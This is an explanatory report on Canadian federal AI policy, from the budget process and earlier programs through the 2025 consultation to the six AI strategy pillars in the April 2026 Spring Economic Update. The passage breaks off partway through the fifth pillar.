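# The six pillars of Canada's AI strategy in the 2026 Spring Economic Update

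## Canadian AI policy before 2025, and how federal money is announced

The Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026*, released on 28 April 2026, listed six pillars, or groups of aims, for a national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) that the government had not yet published. The update attached no money to any of the pillars, and several took up programs or bills that earlier governments had begun. Judging the list therefore requires some knowledge of how the federal government announces spending and what it had already tried.

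### Budgets, updates and strategies

A Canadian budget is a plan that the Department of Finance writes in consultation with the prime minister and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The finance minister presents it to the House of Commons. Spending announcements in a budget usually come with a profile, which lists the amount to be spent each year. But a budget authorizes neither spending nor tax changes, as Pu (2025) explains in *The Parliamentary Financial Cycle*, a Library of Parliament study. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada likewise states in *Examining Public Spending*, a guide for parliamentarians, that the budget has "no legal authority".

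Parliament must separately authorize the tax and spending measures that a budget announces. To raise a tax, a minister first moves a ways and means motion, which sets the limits of the change, and then introduces a bill, usually a budget implementation bill. To spend, the government tables estimates, which list what each department needs and divide it into "votes" that cap the spending for a stated purpose. The House approves the estimates and passes an appropriation bill, which then goes to the Senate. The main estimates are due by 1 March, a month before the fiscal year begins. Supplementary estimates, usually tabled in May, November and February, cover spending that was not ready in time for the main estimates. Budget implementation acts and other laws can also authorize spending.

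According to Pu, authority under an appropriation act lapses at the end of the fiscal year, so a minister who promises a sum "over five years" normally has to ask Parliament for each year's share. Pu adds that a department may move funds between programs within the same vote without asking or telling Parliament. A government can therefore start something new with money it announced for something else.

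An economic update is less formal than a budget. The finance minister uses it to report on the economy and federal finances between budgets. A budget leads to up to four days of debate and a vote that a government can hardly survive losing, whereas ministers have sometimes presented updates to a committee or released them outside Parliament. An update can still include new spending. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne tabled the April 2026 update with a notice of ways and means motion (Government of Canada, *Spring Economic Update 2026 speech*, 2026). In *Focus on nation-building* (2026), the public affairs firm NATIONAL counted $37.5 billion (Canadian dollars, like every sum that follows) in proposed new spending in the update, two thirds of it for a new sovereign wealth fund. The government could therefore have included a figure for each AI pillar if it had had one ready.

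A spring update was new. Governments had usually presented budgets in February or March and updates in the fall, until Champagne swapped the two in October 2025. The Department of Finance Canada gave two reasons in *Government of Canada modernizes its budgeting approach to deliver generational investments* (2025). The first was that a fall budget lets builders plan over the winter for the construction season. The second was that it brings the budget and the main estimates into line. Officials had prepared the estimates in late fall, months before the budget, and generally had to leave out whatever the budget then announced. Measures from a November budget can be in the estimates by 1 March, as the Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Commons committee had both asked. BNN Bloomberg noted in *Federal government will release budgets in the fall instead of the spring* (2025) that Canada had not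 had a budget since April 2024, and that the budget officer had forecast a sharply higher deficit less than two weeks earlier. The government presented the first fall budget on 4 November 2025.

Under the new calendar, AI funding that the government first announces in spring or summer has to go through supplementary estimates or wait for the next fiscal year, unless a department can cover it from money Parliament has already approved.

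A strategy is not part of this cycle. A department publishes one when its minister is ready, Parliament does not have to approve it, and it authorizes no spending. It may include new money, meaning funding announced for the first time, or restate sums from earlier budgets, and the difference is seldom prominent in the press release. The full AI strategy is a document of this kind. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The department most involved in AI strategies is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry. ISED designs and oversees AI programs but mostly pays other bodies to run them, under contracts known as contribution agreements.

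### Programs and sums, 2017 to 2024

Federal AI strategy initially focused on researchers. The 2017 budget gave $125 million to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, whose first phase ran to 2022. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) led the strategy. It paid for chairs to draw AI researchers to Canadian universities and keep them there, and brought together three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists the funding for each phase. Canada had a lead to protect at the time, because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had built up their research groups there.

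The second phase shifted toward getting companies to use the research. The government set aside $443.8 million for it in the 2021 budget, to last until 2031, and launched it in June 2022 (Government of Canada, 2022). CIFAR again received the largest share, $208 million over ten years. The Global Innovation Clusters, five groups that bring firms and researchers together on industrial projects, received $125 million. The three institutes received $60 million to help businesses apply AI, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada $40 million for researchers' computing, and the Standards Council of Canada $8.6 million for work on AI standards. In December 2024, the government added $174 million through the Fall Economic Statement, an economic update like the one that listed the pillars sixteen months later.

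*Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by ISED's own audit branch, found uneven results. The institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, and 84% of the CIFAR chairs who answered a survey called the program extremely important, though a favourable answer is unsurprising because the program funded their chairs. Business adoption of AI, usually measured as the share of firms that use it to produce goods or services, was low. The evaluation put it at 4.7% in 2024, which ranked Canada 28th among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many firms could not see a business case for AI. Young AI companies struggled to raise money in Canada, and 62% of venture capital investment in 2022–23 was foreign. Interviewees also complained that the various federal AI programs did not fit together well.

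The evaluators found long delays in providing compute, the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The Alliance had $40 million for dedicated machines for AI researchers, but it selected them 1.75 years late, after a slow procurement that had to satisfy many parties while equipment was scarce. Agreeing how to divide up the processors took more time. Meanwhile, the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had raised demand far beyond what $40 million could meet.

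The government responded with a much larger AI package of $2.4 billion, which Justin Trudeau announced on 7 April 2024, nine days before that year's budget. The announcement lists each item in the package (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024).

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $2 billion | Build computing infrastructure and help researchers and companies gain access to it |
| Regional Development Agencies | $200 million | Support AI start-ups, and adoption in sectors such as agriculture, health care and manufacturing |
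| AI Assist Program, National Research Council | $100 million | Help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) build and deploy AI |
| Sectoral Workforce Solutions Program | $50 million | Retrain workers whose jobs AI may disrupt |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Study and reduce the risks of advanced AI |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | $5.1 million | Enforce an AI law that was then still a bill |

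More than four fifths of the package was for compute. The government did not say how it would divide that part until 5 December 2024, when Champagne, then industry minister, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy after a summer consultation with more than 1,000 participants. Up to $700 million would go to companies and consortiums building commercial AI data centres in Canada, and up to $1 billion would go to public infrastructure. For the public infrastructure, ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* lists a new national supercomputer, a smaller secure facility for government and industry, and up to $200 million of quick additions to existing systems. The remaining $300 million would help Canadian firms, especially SMEs, pay for computing time.

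None of this money was new. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) acknowledged that the whole $2 billion came from Budget 2024. The government had announced the same sum before the budget, in the budget and in a strategy eight months later, so adding up the headlines would have given $6 billion. When ISED's evaluators wrote their report, federal funding for new compute had "yet to hit the ground".

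"Sovereign" in the title refers to compute operated under Canadian control and Canadian law. In 2024 the government described its aim more narrowly, as infrastructure that was both Canadian-owned and located in Canada. A data centre in Quebec owned by an American cloud company would meet only the location requirement. The aim reflected concern about the country's reliance on foreign cloud platforms, which the evaluators considered a problem for control over data and for keeping intellectual property in Canada.

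Champagne had opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024, three weeks before the compute launch. It has $50 million over five years and a small office inside ISED, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Others do most of the research, with CIFAR funding projects that scientists propose and the National Research Council carrying out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity. By late 2025 the council had 13 of these projects under way, including work on detecting deepfakes and on the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The institute also tests models jointly with other members of an international network of similar bodies. Its role is limited to research, testing and advice. The AI and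 Data Commissioner was to handle enforcement, but Parliament first had to pass a law creating the post.

### The bills that died in January 2025

Canada did have the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for business. The act dates from 2000 and generally requires companies to get consent to collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. It therefore applies when a company trains a model on people's data or feeds customer records into one. It has no rules specific to AI systems, so it does not require a lender, for example, to check whether its credit model treats applicants unfairly. The federal privacy commissioner, who oversees the act, can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order them or impose a fine.

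In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and regulate AI. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the bill contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, an act to create a privacy tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted that AIDA would have been Canada's first AI legislation.

AIDA would have placed duties on anyone who designed, developed, offered or managed an AI system in international or interprovincial trade. They would have had to assess whether the system was "high-impact" and, if it was, take measures against the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, and keep records. An analysis that an MP quoted in Parliament (openparliament.ca) lists similar duties and calls the draft far less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act. The law firm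 BLG (2022) noted a further duty to report material harm to the minister, who could publish information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Reckless deployment that caused serious harm would have been a crime.

The bill had two main weaknesses. Most of its duties depended on the meaning of "high-impact", which it left to later regulations. The law firm Blakes also observed that the commissioner who was to enforce the bill would have worked inside the ministry, without independence. The department responsible for promoting the AI industry would therefore also have policed it. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee studying the bill a long set of amendments. They dealt with which systems counted as high-impact, added obligations for general-purpose systems such as the models behind chatbots, and strengthened the commissioner's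 role. The bill had passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, seven months earlier, but it never came out of committee.

In February 2024, the government introduced a separate bill, C-63, to address harm on social media. Its Online Harms Act would have required large social media services to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, build in protections for children, and quickly remove material that sexually victimized a child and intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties with fines. C-63 covered AI-generated images posted on these services, but it was not written for conversations with AI chatbots. The bill would also have toughened penalties for hate crimes and revived a route for complaints about hate speech. Civil liberties groups attacked those parts as a threat to free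 expression, and the dispute slowed the whole bill.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session along with any government bills that have not become law, so C-27 and C-63 both lapsed that day. A later government that wanted them would have to introduce them again. This left the $5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner without a law to create the post.

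That left Canada with PIPEDA, a research institute and a voluntary code of conduct from September 2023 for makers of generative AI, which companies including Cohere, TELUS and IBM had signed. When the pillars appeared, Sonja Solomun, deputy director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, told Global News for *What's in the AI strategy?* (2026) that Canada was still the only G7 country without some form of modern online harms law.

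## Preparing the new strategy, May 2025 to April 2026

Mark Carney's Liberals won the federal election of 28 April 2025, less than four months after the two bills lapsed. On 13 May Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, a former journalist who had just won his first seat in Parliament. Solomon became Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and was also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario. Until then the industry minister had handled most AI policy, according to paNOW's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025).

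### A minister for adoption

Solomon gave his first speech as minister in Ottawa in June 2025. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). He had four priorities: scaling up the Canadian AI industry, getting more people and firms to use AI, making sure Canadians trusted it, and securing Canadian sovereignty over it. Regulation would come in steps, beginning with privacy and data protection. Solomon argued that regulating alone would be a "waste of time" for Canada because the United States and China did not want to accept constraints on AI. He said Bill C-27 was "not gone", but the government would have to re-examine it.

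*AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, an article on the same speech from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, gives more detail on adoption. Solomon suggested that smaller firms might get tax credits or flow-through shares, which let a company pass its tax deductions on to investors. He also said that adopting AI could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to 8%. BetaKit contrasted this with a US National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces that found limited productivity gains from chatbots.

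Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the speech but told BetaKit that Canada stood to gain more from selling AI tools than from using them, and that Canadians needed to own the technology. A program that subsidizes adoption can pay for American software as easily as Canadian software, so it does not necessarily support Canadian ownership.

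On regulation, Solomon also said he would not "go into a little black box, do a consultation with 5,000 people" and then have Canada go it alone. Four months later, he opened a consultation on the whole strategy that drew more than 10,000 people.

### The task force and its critics

On 24 September 2025 Solomon told the ALL IN conference in Montreal that he would table a "refreshed" strategy that year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to Global News' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025). Two days later he named an AI Strategy Task Force and announced a public consultation for 1 to 31 October, as CADE's *Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force and opens public consultation* (2025) reports. He called the month a "national sprint". Task force members were to consult their own networks and write reports, while anyone else could answer a 26-question online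 survey. Both used the same eight themes.

| Theme | Members | Questions | Among the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 | Gail Murphy, University of British Columbia; Michael Bowling, University of Alberta |
| Adoption across industry and governments | 3 | 3 | Olivier Blais, Moov.AI; Dan Debow, Build Canada |
| Commercialization | 3 | 3 | Louis Têtu, Coveo; Michael Serbinis, League |
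| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 | Patrick Pichette, Inovia Capital; Benjamin Bergen, Council of Canadian Innovators |
| Safe AI and public trust | 4 | 3 | Joelle Pineau, Cohere; Taylor Owen, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy |
| Education and skills | 4 | 3 | Natiea Vinson, First Nations Technology Council; Sarah Ryan, Canadian Union of Public Employees |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 | Garth Gibson, VDURA; Ian Rae, Aptum |
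| Security | 3 | 3 | Shelly Bruce, Centre for International Governance Innovation; Sam Ramadori, LawZero |

None of the eight themes was about foreign partnerships. Foreign partnerships became a separate pillar in April 2026, after Canada signed a declaration on AI with Germany that February.

Solomon first announced 26 members, then added Ryan, the only member from a trade union, and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 11 of the 28 under the name of a company or investment firm, and others led groups that represent business. In a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, said the group was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies". She wanted more attention to the risks for culture, the environment and workers.

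More than 150 people and organizations signed an open letter asking Solomon for more time, a more balanced task force and a rewritten survey. OpenMedia, a digital rights group that joined the protest, complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the survey asked almost nothing about harms and risks. That is a little overstated, since three questions were about safe systems and public trust, three were about security, and one education question mentioned AI's biases. But none asked about job losses, the environment or artists' copyright. Some of the signatories went on to organize a rival "People's Consultation on AI", which took submissions until mid-March 2026.

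Solomon had already answered some of this on the day he named the task force. He said that government suffered from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis" and that a tight timetable would keep the policy from going out of date, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*. He considered the membership balanced "in all sorts of ways" but conceded that it was not perfect, and said everyone else could use the public survey.

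The experts' timetable slipped. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government published the task force reports only in early February 2026, and that it had given the public no extension.

### What 11,300 people wrote

ISED's public consultation was the largest in the department's history, with about 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 participants. ISED summarized the results in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dates to 2 February.

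The participants volunteered, so the results do not show what Canadians in general think. About 83% answered as individuals. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology. Of the 3,132 who gave a location for their organization, 39% were in Ontario and only 7.6% in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Only four of the people who gave their age were under 18.

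ISED used AI to analyze the answers, which it says saved months. Survey software picked out keywords and sentiment, and what ISED calls a classification pipeline cleaned the text and sorted each answer by question, theme and sentiment. The pipeline used four large language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Staff checked the work at several stages, and outside researchers commented on the method. ISED reports that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses in the right category. If that rate holds for the whole set, up to about 6,500 answers may be in the wrong one. ISED also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output.

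Overall, respondents urged "a cautious, sovereignty-focused approach", ISED wrote. They wanted Canada to keep its AI researchers, build computing facilities under Canadian control, and stop intellectual property from leaving the country. They also asked for independent audits, risk-based certification, and penalties for companies that broke the rules. Many were sceptical of generative AI in particular and warned of an investment bubble, lost jobs, and the energy and water that data centres use. Artists and Indigenous communities objected to the unauthorized use of creative works, and respondents asked for opt-in consent and fair payment.

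The task force's 32 reports made many of the same points but put more emphasis on speed and growth. Several members wanted the federal government to act as an anchor customer, a large, dependable early buyer whose orders help a young company grow. They also proposed simpler procurement, fast-track immigration for leading researchers, changes to research tax credits, and national computing centres. For safety, they suggested trust labels, independent auditing and risk tiers. Some recommended legislation to assert control over foreign cloud providers.

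ISED also received nearly 300 papers and letters outside the survey. Businesses asked for regulatory reforms that favour Canadian-owned SMEs. Government bodies wanted independent oversight and human rights assessments of AI systems. Non-governmental organizations called for strong copyright protection and a say for unions and Indigenous peoples in setting research agendas.

Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who now runs the AI firm Aperture, read some of the task force reports and found that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not" (BetaKit, *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*). Task force members disagreed about whether to pick winning companies or support a broad range of them, and whether to move fast or first take time to build trust. A consultation cannot settle questions like these, but it can show how many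 people take each side. ISED's summary gives almost no such figures.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, made this the centre of a wider criticism. Attard-Frost accused ISED of merging conflicting recommendations, such as robust regulation and rapid growth, into "a false consensus". ISED had not published its prompts or classification criteria, or explained how reviewers checked the output. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. ISED described the exercise as "Canadian-centred", but three of the four models came from American companies.

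ISED did publish the raw answers, so others could do their own count. In April 2026, journalists did one for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. They took four themes from the government's summary, used a text-analysis tool to find respondents' most common terms, and listed keywords for each theme. They then used a short program to search every entry for those keywords.

| Theme | Share of entries with at least one keyword |
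|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The most common word family was "ethics", ahead of "sector", "industry" and "investment". BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as worried about the harms of AI as they were excited about its economic benefits.

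A keyword count doesn't fully support that claim. The program counted words like "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, so a respondent who praised Canada's ethical research would have counted as worried. Some of the vocabulary also came from the survey questions, one of which asked how to keep research "ethically grounded", while others asked about risks and investment. The environment figure is stronger evidence because respondents raised the subject without being asked about it.

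When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, a spokesperson for Solomon's office pointed to the summary and the data file and said the government was still working to reach underrepresented groups. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in federal consultations on digital policy in 2018, told BetaKit that such reports are only meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion and the policy direction.

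Opinion polls, which try to sample the whole population, found that wariness about AI and demand for safeguards extended well beyond the people who filled in the survey. In a Leger poll from August 2025, 85% of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools. In November, North Poll Strategies asked people to choose between a government that was sceptical of AI and one that supported it for the sake of the economy, and 60% chose the sceptical one. CJME reported both results.

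### AI in the November 2025 budget

The budget of 4 November 2025 came four days after the consultation closed, too soon to use the results, and the next budget was a year away. The AI section of Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) contains one large sum of money and several statements of intent.

| Measure | Sum | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure, giving public and private researchers access to compute | $925.6 million over five years from 2025–26 | $800 million already set aside, $125.6 million new |
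| TechStat, a Statistics Canada program to measure how organizations use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy | $25 million over six years from 2025–26, and $4.5 million ongoing | Existing departmental resources |
| Memoranda of understanding between the AI minister and promising AI infrastructure projects | None stated | – |
| Permission for the Canada Infrastructure Bank to invest in AI infrastructure | None stated | – |
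| Options for attracting private capital to the National Research Council's photonics fabrication centre | None stated | – |

The $800 million came from the compute strategy of December 2024, according to BetaKit's *Minister Solomon*, so the government was announcing part of that money for the fourth time. *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025), from the Dais, a Toronto policy institute, reported that almost 90% of direct AI funding was not new. The table gives a similar share, 87% ($825 million of $950.6 million), excluding the ongoing TechStat money. During the election campaign, Carney had promised a further $2.5 billion for broadband and data centres.

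The Dais took the lack of new programs as a good sign, because it suggested that the government was waiting for the results of the consultation. Solomon told BetaKit that there were none because the government wanted to "fix some key things" first. In the budget, the finance department promised a new AI strategy "by the end of 2025" and said the government would consider new AI incentives.

The budget also included plans to use AI within government. A new Office of Digital Transformation would lead AI adoption across departments, though The Dais found no dedicated money for it and noted cuts to training for public servants. Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer systems, would develop a Canadian-made AI tool with the Department of National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget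 reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Canadian AI companies would help build it. The Canada Revenue Agency would use more AI to process claims for research tax credits, at no extra cost.

Some larger sums could benefit AI companies and researchers, though they were not specifically for AI. The Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, was to receive $1 billion over three years for a fund that invests in venture capital funds and draws in pension money. Another $750 million would help firms that struggle to raise money at an early stage of growth, with details to follow in 2026. The government also offered up to $1.7 billion to recruit researchers from abroad in all fields, including $1 billion over 13 years for research chairs. Quantum technology received $334.3 million over five years.

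### From "this year" to "very soon"

Solomon promised the strategy for 2025, saying that it had been due at the end of 2026 but that Canada "can't afford to wait". The finance department repeated the 2025 date in the budget. Solomon then told an audience at a Toronto innovation hub that the strategy would probably come out in 2026, and on 3 December ISED briefing notes gave the timing as "over the coming months". The reason given at this stage was the need to work through more than 11,000 submissions. On 11 December the Canadian Press reported that an in-house AI system was still translating and summarizing them (Medicine Hat News, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, 2025).

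In late January the cabinet discussed the strategy at a retreat in Quebec City, and Solomon gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new target. Osman (2026) reported in *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa's focus in Q1, Solomon says* that Solomon would not say whether any money would come with the strategy. In its February summary, ISED wrote only that the strategy would appear in 2026.

The quarter ended on 31 March without a strategy. That day Solomon said the strategy was "ready to go" but world events had delayed it (Hemmadi, 2026). In April a spokesperson told Global News that it was coming "soon", and on 28 April, when the spring update set out the six pillars, Solomon's office said "shortly". On 4 May Solomon said "very soon". He told reporters that the industry had changed dramatically since the consultation and that he was still consulting, citing recent meetings with labour leaders,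 environmentalists and young people (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

These explanations are hard to reconcile. The volume of submissions explains the delay up to February, when ISED published its summary, but not the four months after that. And if the strategy was ready at the end of March, it is odd that Solomon was still consulting on it in May. The groups he named then were mostly those that critics had said in October were missing from the task force, so the government may have granted some of the extra time it had refused.

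### Pressure for safety rules

While the strategy was late, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, drew attention to the risks of AI, which Solomon had played down in his first speech. After the shooting, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the perpetrator's ChatGPT account. BetaKit reported that Solomon met the company and pressed it for more transparency and stronger safety measures, but he had no AI law he could use to require them.

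Solomon also met Anthropic representatives about Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could expose weaknesses in secure computer systems. Anthropic had limited the model's release, which Solomon called a "responsible path".

By April 2026 he was describing his approach to regulation as "light, tight, right". He promised privacy safeguards, including rules on deepfakes and children's sensitive data, and told an audience in Ottawa that the approach would be "airtight" on bias, racism and hate. He said the government was also looking at ways to make algorithms more transparent, to help show whether a system has a built-in bias against marginalized groups. This went beyond the privacy and data protection he had offered in June 2025, though most of it still existed only in speeches.

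Experts who spoke to Global News that month worried that Solomon had spent his first year promoting adoption and the AI industry ahead of safety, and chatbots were among their concerns. Marc Miller, the culture minister, was responsible for a new online harms bill. He promised that it would cover chatbots as well as social media but would not say when he would introduce it.

The effect of Tumbler Ridge on the strategy is unclear. Solomon does not mention the shooting in his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which he launched in June. He credits the consultation, the task force, and groups concerned about "economic growth, AI safety, and the welfare of children".

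In April, by-election wins and members crossing the floor from other parties turned the Liberal minority into a majority, as BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* (2026) noted. The government therefore no longer needed opposition votes to pass a privacy or online harms bill in the House of Commons.

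## What the April 2026 update said and left out

The government published the six pillars on page 66 of a document more than 150 pages long. They take up about half a page in the first chapter, under the heading "The Government's Vision: Artificial Intelligence for All". They appear between the Build Communities Strong Fund, a $51 billion program for hospitals, roads and other local infrastructure, and a tax exemption for owners who sell their business to a trust for its employees. The next part of the chapter covers strategies for particular industries, such as the $6.9 billion one for car makers, but not AI.

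In a short introduction, the government promises that the coming strategy will respond to the consultation and the task force. It says Canadians want AI that is "safe and sovereign", along with wider adoption, new economic opportunities, stronger public services and a better quality of life. The descriptions of the six pillars total about 190 words, excluding titles, and include no sum of money, no date, and no name of a department, program or bill. Readers can judge the pillars only by their wording, and several of the verbs and adjectives could mean very different things in practice.

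### Pillar 1: Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding our Democracy

The aim is public trust, without which the government says AI will not "deliver on its promise". It says trust requires "modern" laws on privacy and online safety, a strong national capacity for AI safety work, and secure government systems. Listing these as requirements is not quite the same as promising them, but ministers had already promised the privacy and online safety laws elsewhere.

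The word "modern" doesn't specify what the laws would contain. Under PIPEDA, the privacy commissioner cannot issue orders or fines, and the pillar doesn't indicate whether that would change. It also doesn't mention a law on AI systems themselves, like the lapsed AIDA. Sonia Ouslis, a spokesperson for Solomon, told Global News that "modern privacy" included data sovereignty and protections for copyright and intellectual property, and that a bill to update PIPEDA would cover them. This is surprising because PIPEDA deals with personal information, while Canada protects creative works under a separate Copyright Act. An illustrator whose drawings end up in a company's training data has a copyright complaint but usually no privacy complaint.

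The day after the update, reporters asked Marc Miller whether his online harms bill would be ready that spring. "I'm not going to guarantee anything," he said, except that the government would make sure children were safe.

"Strong national AI safety capabilities" presumably refers to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the government does not name it. The phrase could mean more money for the institute, the power to demand access to companies' models, or just the research and testing it was already doing. "Secure government systems" could likewise mean protecting federal computers against attackers who use AI, or checking the AI tools that departments buy.

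Democracy appears only in the title. The text under it does not mention elections, deepfakes or disinformation, although the same chapter includes funding for related work. Elections Canada was to get $11 million to carry out changes to election law that protect against "evolving threats". Another $32 million, taken from the defence department's existing budget, would expand the Rapid Response Mechanism, a foreign ministry program that identifies and counters foreign information manipulation. The government did not connect either item to the AI strategy.

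### Pillar 2: Empowering Canadians

The government writes that Canada "must become an AI skills nation" where AI creates good jobs. It proposes to achieve this through access to AI training and education for all Canadians and the inclusion of Canadian voices, languages and culture.

The promise of access to training for every Canadian is the broadest on the page, but it could mean anything from a free online course to a funded college place for everyone who wants one, which would cost far more. Provinces run the schools and colleges, so the federal government would have to work through them or fund training another way, and it doesn't say which. It also doesn't mention workers who lose their jobs to AI, a subject the earlier consultation survey skipped too.

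The government has made these choices for another skills program in the same update. Team Canada Strong, a plan to bring young people into the skilled trades, has a target of 80,000 to 100,000 new workers by 2030–31. Employers can get up to $10,000 for each apprentice, and apprentices get $400 a week during classroom training. The program costs almost $6 billion over five years, before the finance department subtracts money it had already set aside and the revenue it expects. The update includes no target, grant or start date for AI skills.

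The wording on culture is even vaguer. Representing Canadian languages might mean paying for French and Indigenous-language data so that models work better in those languages, or giving artists seats on an advisory body. Artists who responded to the consultation had asked for opt-in consent and fair payment when companies train models on their work, but the pillar includes neither.

### Pillar 3: Powering AI Adoption for Shared Prosperity

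The government argues that the economic gains from AI will come from "putting it to work across the Canadian economy". It commits to supporting faster adoption among small and medium-sized businesses and to transforming public services. It also wants Canada to develop "pro-worker, industrial AI technologies".

The update does not define "pro-worker". The term may mean building tools that make employees more productive instead of replacing them, or giving unions a say in how employers use AI. The federal government could pursue the first through research grants, while the second might require changes to labour law, which is mostly provincial. "Industrial" suggests a focus on factories, mines and farms more than on consumer chatbots, though this reading is a guess based on a single word.

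The pillar doesn't specify what kind of support SMEs would get. Solomon had floated tax credits and flow-through shares in June 2025, but the pillar includes neither. It also sets no adoption target, even though ISED's evaluators had supplied a baseline of 4.7% of businesses in 2024. Nothing in the pillar favours Canadian products, so it does not address Benjamin Bergen's concern about Canadian ownership.

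The update's promise to transform the delivery of public services "to deliver better services" is circular. Elsewhere in the update, the government put $473 million over five years into federal services without mentioning AI. Most of that money is for a new Old Age Security computer platform, staff to process pension claims, call-centre agents and a telephone system. The government also announced a 20% cut over three years in its spending on management and other consulting, which includes outside advice on information technology. Departments planning to adopt AI would therefore have less money for outside help, unless the strategy gave them more.

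### Pillar 4: Building the Canadian Sovereign AI Foundation

The government promises to help build sovereign compute "at scale" and to make it "resilient, sustainable, and under Canadian governance". It also promises to enlarge the country's pool of AI researchers and talent.

"Under Canadian governance" is probably the most consequential phrase in the passage. In 2024 the government wanted compute that was both Canadian-owned and located in Canada. Governance could be a looser test. For example, an American company could own a data centre in Alberta while a Canadian body sets the rules for who may use it and how. One could argue that this passes, because Canadian law applies to the building and everything in it. But American law also applies to the owner, and US authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. The wording leaves open whether such a data centre counts as sovereign.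 If it does, Canada can expand its computing capacity quickly with the help of the big cloud companies. If it does not, Canadian firms have to build and finance much more themselves.

The government gives no megawatt figure for "at scale," and "support" could mean grants, loans, cheap electricity, faster permits or a promise to rent the machines. It also does not mention the $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure that it announced less than six months earlier, or the agreements with data centre developers that the budget authorized Solomon to seek.

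It also doesn't explain what "sustainable" means. About ten pages later, the government predicts that electricity's share of Canada's energy use will double from about 20% in the coming decades, and promises a discussion paper on expanding the grid. It attributes the growth to "new technologies" and to industries switching to electricity, without mentioning data centres.

At least one talent program was already running. The Government of Canada's timeline of the past year lists 24 March as the closing date for a first round of applications to recruit international researchers. That program covers all fields, and the update has no figure for how many of the recruits would work on AI. The three national AI institutes do not appear in the talent pillar.

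### Pillar 5: Scaling Canadian Champions

The strategy will "unlock growth capital" and use government as a "strategic anchor customer" to help AI companies grow in Canada. At 22 words, this pillar's description is the shortest of the six.

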